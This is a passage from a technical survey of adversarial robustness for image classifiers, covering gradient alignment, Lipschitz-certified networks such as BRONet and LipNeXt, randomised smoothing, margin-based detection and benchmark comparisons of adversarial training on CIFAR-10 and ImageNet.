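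On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15%, compared with 25.37% for GradAlign and 26.90% for weight-averaged PGD. No resets occurred in those runs, so the gains came from the underlying method. Resetting also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the weight average eventually drifts along with the weights. Four runs are too few to rule out occasional collapses.

### A more robust network with less alignment

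*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) found that the more robust of two networks had the less steady gradients, the opposite of what we would expect if alignment within the budget measured robustness. The study used PGD to train small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of clothing. It measured steadiness as the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of a PGD attack, on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

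| Training budget | Cosine at the first step | Accuracy under PGD at 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule emphasises the 60-point difference in the last column, but the two networks differ by only about two points at an attack budget of 0.1, where the main analysis measures alignment. It is fairer to conclude that networks with similar robustness can have very different alignment. Low alignment can also make PGD, the only kind of attack the study used, less effective, so some of the second network's apparent robustness might come from gradient masking. Testing with AutoAttack would help settle this.

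Even so, the result agrees with the theory. A network with small but irregular gradients can be robust, while the logistic regression model was not robust despite its perfectly regular gradients.

### Alignment with the image

The input gradients of an ordinary image classifier usually look like noise. The gradients of an adversarially trained classifier often show the outline of the object, and researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

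One calculation links alignment with the image directly to ε_L. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each layer normally adds), doubling every pixel value doubles every logit. It follows that z_k = ∇z_k · x wherever the gradient exists. The margin over a rival j is then (∇z_y − ∇z_j) · x, and dividing it by the ℓ2 gradient gap gives

(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · cos(x, ∇z_y − ∇z_j)

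In these networks, the estimated distance to the boundary, ε_L, is the length of the image times the cosine between the image and the gradient difference. Alignment with the image and a large ε_L are therefore the same property, and neither causes the other. Adding the same function to every logit can't inflate the estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between two gradients.

Very little alignment is needed, though. An image with 3,072 pixel values of 0.5 has a length of 27.7, so a cosine of 0.018 between the gradient and the image is enough to put the estimated boundary 0.5 away, and nobody would see a resemblance at that level. Most networks also have bias terms, which add a constant to the margin and break the equality. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why the gradients of robust networks look like objects.

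There is evidence that the visual resemblance follows from robustness. In an early example, Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the smallest change that would flip the classification of a handwritten 1. With weight decay or dropout, ℓ2 perturbations of 1.2 and 1.1 respectively were enough, and the result was still clearly a 1. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the perturbation had to be 2.6, and the altered digit looked halfway between a 1 and an 8, although the penalty includes no measure of human perception. This is a single digit chosen as an illustration, but later work found the same tendency in much larger networks.

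Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for why some networks' gradients look meaningful to people. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and most small changes to a photograph lead away from natural images, towards ones that look like static. If such changes barely affect a network's output, its gradient has only a small component in those directions. The rest of the gradient points towards other natural images, so it looks meaningful.

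They found this pattern in networks trained with gradient penalties, with random noise and with adversarial examples. Their account also implies that more robustness doesn't always bring more alignment. An excessively robust network becomes insensitive to the meaningful changes too, which reduces both its alignment and its accuracy.

Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) tested whether aligning gradients makes a classifier robust in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained classifiers without adversarial examples, using an objective designed to make each logit's gradient point towards images of that logit's class. Some of the target directions came from example images and others from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These classifiers were significantly more robust than ordinary ones, and their robustness increased with alignment.

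Training for alignment can therefore produce robustness, but it is hard to say how much the alignment itself contributes, because the target directions also give the network extra information about what each class looks like, and the training may shorten the gradients or reduce curvature. A cosine does not constrain the gradient's length, so ε_L alone wouldn't predict the gain.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much simpler target. They trained a network to concentrate its input gradients on the edges in an image, without explicitly penalizing their size, and this too improved robustness significantly. Concentrating a gradient can help against an ℓ∞ attacker because it lowers the ℓ1 norm for a given ℓ2 norm. In the earlier example, a gradient difference with an ℓ2 norm of 2.24, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, had an ℓ1 norm of 124. If it occupies only a tenth of the pixel values,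 the ℓ1 norm falls to 39. With a margin of 3, the ℓ∞ estimate then rises from 0.024 to 0.076, well above 8/255.

This calculation describes one possible mechanism, and the edge training may work for other reasons. Concentration is not enough by itself, since Mehouachi and Jabari saw gradients become more concentrated just as FGSM training collapsed, although the gradients were also growing in that case.

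*DeepDefense* (2025) aligns input gradients with the network's own features at several layers. It splits a perturbation into a part parallel to the feature vector and a part perpendicular to it. If the gradient is parallel to the features, a small perpendicular change has little effect on the loss. But an attacker can perturb the input along the gradient instead. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest first-order increase in the loss is ε‖∇L‖₂ regardless of the gradient's direction, so changing its direction helps only if the gradient's norm also shrinks or the margin grows.

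The main results of *DeepDefense* come from FGSM, DeepFool, the adaptive PGD used in AutoAttack, and an elastic-net attack, which limits a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. All four attacks follow gradients, which the method reshapes, so Square Attack and adversarial examples made for other networks are better tests of whether the robustness is real.

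## How much robustness can be certified from margins and Lipschitz constants?

A better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies measured for logit penalties, gradient penalties or aligned gradients, but a proven guarantee holds against any attack it covers. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem is impractical for deep networks, so researchers have built networks whose logits can't change quickly anywhere. In these networks, the logit margin alone gives a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

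In 2026 a network of this kind reached 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. These perturbations are much smaller than those in a standard ℓ∞ attack.

### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the vector of logits z and Euclidean distances, this means

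‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

Suppose an attack moves the logit vector by a distance s. It does most damage to the lead of class y over class j if z_y falls by s/√2 and z_j rises by s/√2, which reduces the lead by √2 · s. Since s is at most L‖δ‖₂, the remaining lead is at least

(z_y − z_j) − √2 L‖δ‖₂

No rival can draw level while this is positive for the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe from any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

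r = M / (√2 L)

where M is the logit margin. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, were among the first to use this certificate. It is ε_L with the gradient gap replaced by √2 L, which is at least as large as the ℓ2 gap between any two classes at any input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a version for other norms. If L limits the largest logit change per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation, for example, the factor √2 becomes 2.

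L depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once after training. Certifying an image then takes a single forward pass, which both classifies the image and gives its margin. As with ε_L, rescaling the logits can't inflate the result.

### Why ordinary networks get no useful certificate

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for general networks, but multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives an easy upper bound that can be used instead. For example, if one layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, together they can stretch it by at most a factor of 6.

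The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants usually overestimates the network's constant, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Take a layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by one that does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million. Using that product, a margin of 10 would certify an ℓ2 radius of 0.000007.

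Even the exact Lipschitz constant would certify only a small radius for an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and reaches zero about 0.07 away in ℓ2 distance, so L must be at least 103. They also plot a network with L = 1, which certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image. The formula implies that its margin is only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

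### Keeping the constant at 1

Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, so the product of the constants is also at most 1. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the ℓ2 constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Keeping the singular values below 1 is not enough to get good certificates, because many shrinking layers in a row make the logits barely respond to the image. An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector and makes the product bound much tighter.

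The activation functions need similar care. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but sets all negative inputs to zero. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which splits the units into pairs and sorts each pair, preserving the norm of the activation vector.

**Penalties.** Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

to the loss for each weight matrix. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this term alone, with a suitable step size, turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2 at each step. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In training, though, the classification loss keeps pulling the weights away and there is time for only a few such steps per update, so the matrices end up nearly orthogonal. Small errors matter in a deep network. If 20 layers each have a largest singular value of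 1.05, the product is 2.65, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor.

Some recent methods penalise steepness only at sampled points. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to training images and penalises a network when its output changes too much. The paper describes the resulting robustness as empirical, since sampling can't rule out steeper points elsewhere.

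**Orthogonal layers.** A stricter method computes W from free parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a matrix with more rows than columns and training may change its entries freely, as long as no column becomes a combination of the others. Write P for V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying out shows that P² = P and that P is symmetric, so WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P = I, and W is orthogonal. Geometrically, W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest alone.

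With a single column V = (1, 2), the formula gives a matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends the vector (3, 4) to (−1.4, −4.8), and both have length 5. If an update changes V to any other nonzero column, the matrix is still a reflection and still preserves length.

V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V would give W = −I whatever its entries. A single layer of this type can't represent every orthogonal matrix, since W always has −1 as an eigenvalue. The Cayley transform, an older formula for the same purpose, by contrast can't produce any orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Deep networks can make up for these gaps by combining layers.

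Making a convolution's kernel orthogonal doesn't make the convolution itself orthogonal. Lai and colleagues therefore apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. They use the formula for each matrix and then transform back. The resulting network, BRONet, works well, but much of its computation is complex-number arithmetic.

**Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices.** Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, store the orthogonal matrices themselves and change the optimiser. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, so each update instead multiplies the current one by the exponential of a small matrix A:

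W_new = W · exp(A), with Aᵀ = −A

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and W_new is too. In two dimensions, the update rotates W. Training computes A from the part of the gradient that is tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices.

Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but the learning rates for large networks are small, so A is small too. When its norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt replaces exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, this stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. Because the error is always a stretch, it would build up over many thousands of updates, so LipNeXt replaces W with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch.

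LipNeXt also drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which just shifts the image. (They state this for kernels of any size. It holds for small ones, but on a row of four pixels that wraps around, the kernel ½(1, 1, 1, −1) also preserves length.) The network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Because these operations run reliably in low precision, a network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 for a BRONet with 86 million.

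### When the software breaks the proof

These certificates are proved for exact numbers, but the programs that compute them use approximations. Power iteration, a common way to find a layer's largest singular value, approaches the answer from below. If it stops early, L comes out too small and the certified radius too large. An underestimate of 5% in each of 20 layers would multiply the radius by 2.8.

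Brau and colleagues describe a failure of this type of guarantee. A formal analysis found exploitable errors in the reference software for GloRo, a 2021 method. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found far more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificate allowed.

Orthogonal layers have had similar problems. Some formulas rely on a truncated series or an iterative square root, and Lai and colleagues found that one of them stopped producing orthogonal matrices when they changed how the weights were initialised. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) tested existing implementations while building a shared library and found critical errors. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic could also introduce errors, so its final weights are worth checking for orthogonality in higher precision.

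### Training for larger margins

Fixing the Lipschitz constant L at 1 prevents training from raising the logit margin just by scaling up the logits. The margin is then √2 times the certified radius, so a larger margin certifies a larger radius. A radius of 36/255 needs a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 108/255 needs 0.6.

A 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can have valid certificates that are close to zero. The simplest remedy is a hinge loss,

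max(0, √2 Lε − M)

which pushes the margin up until the image has a certificate at radius ε and then stops. Lipschitz-margin training uses a smooth version. It subtracts an offset m, typically √2 Lε, from the correct logit before computing cross-entropy, so the network has to lead by more than m to get a low loss. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t:

t · CE((z − m · e_y)/t, y)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, including the softmax, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

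The temperature t determines how strongly training concentrates on images with small margins. With two classes, the loss pushes the margin M up with a strength of 1/(1 + exp((M − m)/t)), where m is the offset. If the offset is 0.6 and t = 0.1, the strength is 0.98 for an image with a margin of 0.2 and 0.02 for one with a margin of 1.0. At t = 1, the strengths are 0.60 and 0.40, so training keeps enlarging margins that already exceed the offset. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii and reduce clean accuracy.

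GloRo adds a class that means "not certified". Its logit is the highest rival logit plus √2 Lε, so this class has the largest logit whenever the certificate at ε fails. Another loss, EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset of each rival class for the current image.

### Why not enlarge every margin?

Another approach, certificate regularisation, rewards large margins directly by subtracting γ · max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues criticise this approach, arguing that a Lipschitz network doesn't have the capacity for large margins everywhere.

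Their argument uses a loss that is 1 for a misclassified image and falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin grows to τ. They prove that, with high probability, the average of this loss over the training images is at least

P_e − 2R

minus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. P_e is the error rate on new images and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of this type can fit random labels. If R is small, a network can't do much better on its training images than on new ones, so it can't give all the training images large margins while still making mistakes on the test set. They also show that R is at most L/τ times the average length of the training images, so a small Lipschitz constant limits it.

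The theorem is too loose to prove this for real images. For uniformly grey CIFAR-10 images, with L = 1 and τ = 2, R could be as large as 14, which makes the guaranteed minimum negative for a loss between 0 and 1. The experiments are more convincing, because in the networks whose margins Lai and colleagues plotted, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward for margin.

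Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the push on images that already have large margins:

−T(1 − p_y)^β · log p_y

where p_y comes from a softmax with an offset and a temperature T, as above. They use an offset of 2, T = 0.75 and β = 5. For two classes, the factor (1 − p_y)^β is then 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.23 at 1.2 and 0.03 at 2.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii also varied less with logit annealing than with certificate regularisation, as expected if the loss shifts training away from images with large margins. For BRONet-L on CIFAR-10, however, logit annealing made little difference. It raised certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255 and lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. The benefit was larger on ImageNet, where the loss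 alone raised an older network's certified accuracy from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations. Some of the networks also trained on artificial images from diffusion models.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-L | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
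| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-L | 68 million | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
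| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

On CIFAR-10, more data helped more than a larger network. Artificial images added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without extra data raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Extra data has diminishing returns, though. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

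Size helped more on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But the two-billion-parameter network has more than 20 times as many parameters as the BRONet with artificial images, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point higher, though its clean accuracy is almost five points higher. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, with 41.0% clean accuracy. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified 14.2%, but it had only 51 million parameters.

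The true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the accuracy under attack. For a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, Lai and colleagues report 69.9% certified accuracy and 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 36/255, and 40.4% and 62.6% at 108/255. Part of this gap probably arises because the certificate assumes that the margin falls at the maximum possible rate all the way to the boundary.

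### How small the certified budget is

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε and an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers all ℓ∞ attacks only up to a size of about r/55.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ budget it fully covers |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| 443/255 | 8/255 |

The usual certified radius of 36/255 thus covers about two-thirds of a brightness step per pixel value, a twelfth of the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To cover that full budget, a 1-Lipschitz network would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 and a logit margin of 2.46. No training image in the plots of Lai and colleagues had a margin that large. The same radius covers less per pixel value in larger images, and on a 224-by-224 colour image, 36/255 covers less than a tenth of a brightness step.

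A small ℓ2 certificate also covers some perturbations that a standard ℓ∞ test doesn't. For example, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 36/255 can change a single pixel value by 36/255, while an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change it by at most 8/255.

Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet-L with AutoAttack under ℓ∞ budgets. BRONet-L kept 68.8% accuracy at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. The published TRADES network, which has no certificate, kept about 53% at 8/255.

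### Interval bounds

Interval-bound training certifies robustness to ℓ∞ attacks directly. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the attack budget and calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit can take. An image is certified if the lower bound on the correct logit is above the upper bound on every other logit. Training minimises the loss on these worst-case logits.

The ranges are often too wide because the method treats units as if they could vary independently. For example, if two units always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the interval calculation gives a range from −1 to 1. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but the resulting networks classify clean images less accurately.

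In the results that Lai and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with interval bounds had 48.9% clean accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 35.4%, so certification missed at most about 0.1 percentage points of its robust accuracy. The interval-trained network is certainly more robust than BRONet-L at this budget, because 35.3% is a lower bound on its robust accuracy and 21.0% is an upper bound on BRONet-L's. However, BRONet-L's clean accuracy is about 33 percentage points higher.

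At 2/255, the best certified accuracy in the same collection was 62.7%, with 79.8% accuracy on clean images. The best convolutional network of Croce and colleagues had reached 45.8% in 2018.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with an ℓ2 certificate. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top two classes receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes, the certified radius is

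(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64.

This is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Averaging over noise smooths out sharp changes. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, no matter how irregular the original classifier is. The difference between two classes' Φ⁻¹ values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of perturbation, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the formula.

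The exact vote shares are unknown, so the method estimates them by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, which is why most evaluations use no more than 1,000 test images. Sampling error can also produce a false certificate, usually with a probability below 0.1%, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. But the flaws in earlier certification software show that deterministic methods can fail too, and a known error rate of 0.1% may be easier to plan for than an unnoticed bug.

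### Rejecting inputs with small margins

A known Lipschitz constant L also makes the logit margin a reliable way to detect adversarial examples, because it limits the margin an attacker can create in favor of a wrong class. On the clean image, the wrong class's logit is no higher than the correct one's, and a perturbation within the budget ε can raise it relative to the correct one by at most √2 Lε. Rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2 Lε therefore catches every successful adversarial example within the budget, but it also rejects every clean image without a certificate at ε.

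Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to ordinary networks in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They call numerical bounds on these networks' global Lipschitz constants "vacuous" and instead estimate a local constant for each input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested, and 62% to 82% of these rejections came with a proof.

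At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary network, so its success at catching adversarial images there is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. Adversarial training reduced its false alarms to 32.2%, and it still caught at least 99% of the adversarial examples.

### The obstacle of attention

Lipschitz certificates don't yet work well for transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token, such as an image patch, with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Changing a token therefore changes both the weights and the tokens being averaged, and the effect grows with the size of the other tokens.

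If three tokens have the values 0, s and −s and all the layer's parameters are 1, a small change to the first token changes its output by (1 + 2s²)/3 times as much. This factor is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10, and it grows without limit as s increases. Restricting the tokens to a bounded range gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be very large.

Replacing the dot products in attention with negative squared distances makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. LipNeXt uses some ideas from transformer design but moves information between patches with fixed shifts instead of attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

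## Why has adversarial training been favoured?

Adversarial training is still the usual starting point for a robust image classifier because it kept most of its robust accuracy as attacks grew stronger and reached the highest robust accuracy at the standard perturbation budgets. It is also easier to tune than most alternatives, though tuning it still presents problems. However, each training step needs a lot of computation, which makes training slow, and the method lowers clean accuracy and doesn't guarantee robustness.

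### A common test

For years, researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attacks that tested it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public ranking to replace this practice. They count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is often unclear which approaches work. They run AutoAttack on every model at a fixed budget, and also accept results from attacks tailored to a single model, in case a defence is adapted to AutoAttack.

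A model qualifies for the ranking only if its input gradients are generally not zero, its output involves no randomness and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules exclude randomised smoothing, so the ranking doesn't cover every serious defence. But networks trained with margin losses or gradient penalties are eligible, and several are included, so the rules don't explain why adversarial training fills the top places.

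A common test made it risky to rely on short PGD runs, and recent results show why. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, compare modules that adjust a network's internal activations during adversarial training. Their own module, A3, also uses a loss that pulls the logits of a clean image and its attacked version towards the same direction. CAS and CIFS are modules from 2021 that suppress unreliable channels. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

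| Added to adversarial training | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% |

CAS and CIFS appear to improve robustness under PGD but slightly reduce it under AutoAttack. A3 improves robustness by three points under AutoAttack, compared with nine and a half under PGD.

### Matched comparisons

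A fair comparison between approaches needs the same dataset, budget, network and attack, but few comparisons meet all four conditions. The table uses the strongest available test for each approach, and "no match" means that no adversarially trained network seems to have been tested in an equivalent way.

| Approach | Test | Robust accuracy | Adversarial training, same test | Training cost relative to adversarial training |
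|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, 0.3, PGD with 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% | About a quarter (CIFAR-10) |
| Input-margin training (MMA) | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 41.44% | No match | Slightly higher |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 38.50% | No match | Lower, but no matched timing |
| Linearity penalty (LLR) | CIFAR-10, 8/255, attack on each wrong class | 52.81% | 49.79% | About a fifth (ImageNet) |
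| Loss-gradient penalty | ImageNet, 4/255, AutoAttack | 51.58% | 56.12% | 63% per batch |
| One-step training with GradAlign | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 47.99% | 44.33%, or 50.49% with weight averaging | About 80% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | No AutoAttack result | – | No match | No match |
| 1-Lipschitz network (BRONet-L) | CIFAR-10, 8/255, AutoAttack | 21.0% | No match | No match |

LLR beat adversarial training by three points in a matched test on CIFAR-10, and the published LLR network later remained robust under AutoAttack. But the published TRADES network, from the same year, reached 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack with a loss that needs no second derivatives, so there was little reason to switch to LLR. GradAlign is itself a form of adversarial training, with an attack that needs less compute.

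The gradient penalty is the strongest method that trains without adversarial examples, but using a larger network did not narrow its gap to adversarial training. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 53.82% for a gradient-penalised Swin-L, a larger version of the transformer in the table, and 59.56% for an adversarially trained Swin-L.

### The highest robust accuracies

The best CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are now around 75%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% with a vision transformer, ViT-L/2 (one of their tables gives 74.94%). They trained it with TRADES and ten attack steps, mostly on images generated by a diffusion model. The paper compares it with the earlier leaders, all WideResNets, a widened form of residual network.

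| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | Over 302 million | 300 million | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 (2025) | 85 million | 50 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 (2025) | 302 million | 50 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

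Wu and colleagues used a TPU v4-256, a large block of Google's AI chips, but give no total for compute. Their speed of 3.18 batches a second allows an estimate. If an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, 10,000 epochs with batches of 1,024 take about 43 hours. (If it meant all 50 million artificial images, training would have taken almost five years.)

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists one slightly higher figure, 75.28% for MeanSparse, which modifies a WideResNet-94-16 after training, but RobustBench gives the same model 73.10%. RobustBench is meant to show the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, so its lower figure may come from a stronger attack.

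The best ImageNet model on RobustBench's list at 4/255 has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy. It is a Swin-L with roughly 200 million parameters, trained with MIMIR, a method that builds on masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The list's newest entries date from 2024, so better models may exist. The training effort is also hard to judge from the list, because the sample record that RobustBench gives to contributors has fields for the architecture and the use of extra data but none for compute.

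Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from data. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and artificial images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% with 90% artificial images. This 17-point difference is larger than most differences between training methods, so a ranking that mixes models trained with and without extra data can't show which method is best.

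### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the WideResNet-94-16 in the table. They also fitted the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size, the amount of data and the quality of the artificial images.

The laws showed that earlier work had used compute inefficiently. For example, one of their smaller networks, a WideResNet-82-8, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023. The smaller network is half as wide and slightly deeper, which gives it about 30% as many parameters.

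Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and they estimate that human accuracy on attacked images does too. At 8/255, some attacks change a 32-by-32 image so much that it no longer fits its original label. A classifier that agrees with people about such an image would be marked wrong, so 100% is not a sensible target for this test.

Results since then fit the forecast of slow growth but are far from testing the plateau. Wu and colleagues improved on the 2024 result by 1.26 points with less data and a different architecture, so better designs can still beat a forecast based on WideResNets. Their gains from longer training were modest. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised ViT-L/2 from 72.17% to 74.97%. If each further fivefold increase in training added the same 2.8 points, reaching 90% would take more than 5,000 times as much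 training, and the gains would probably shrink.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that robustness grows slowly with more data, in tests with attacks that don't use the network's gradients. Ten times more data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected data were more robust than others trained on far more data. These figures don't transfer directly to AutoAttack at 8/255, but they make it less likely that data volume alone will close the gap.

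### Cost and tuning

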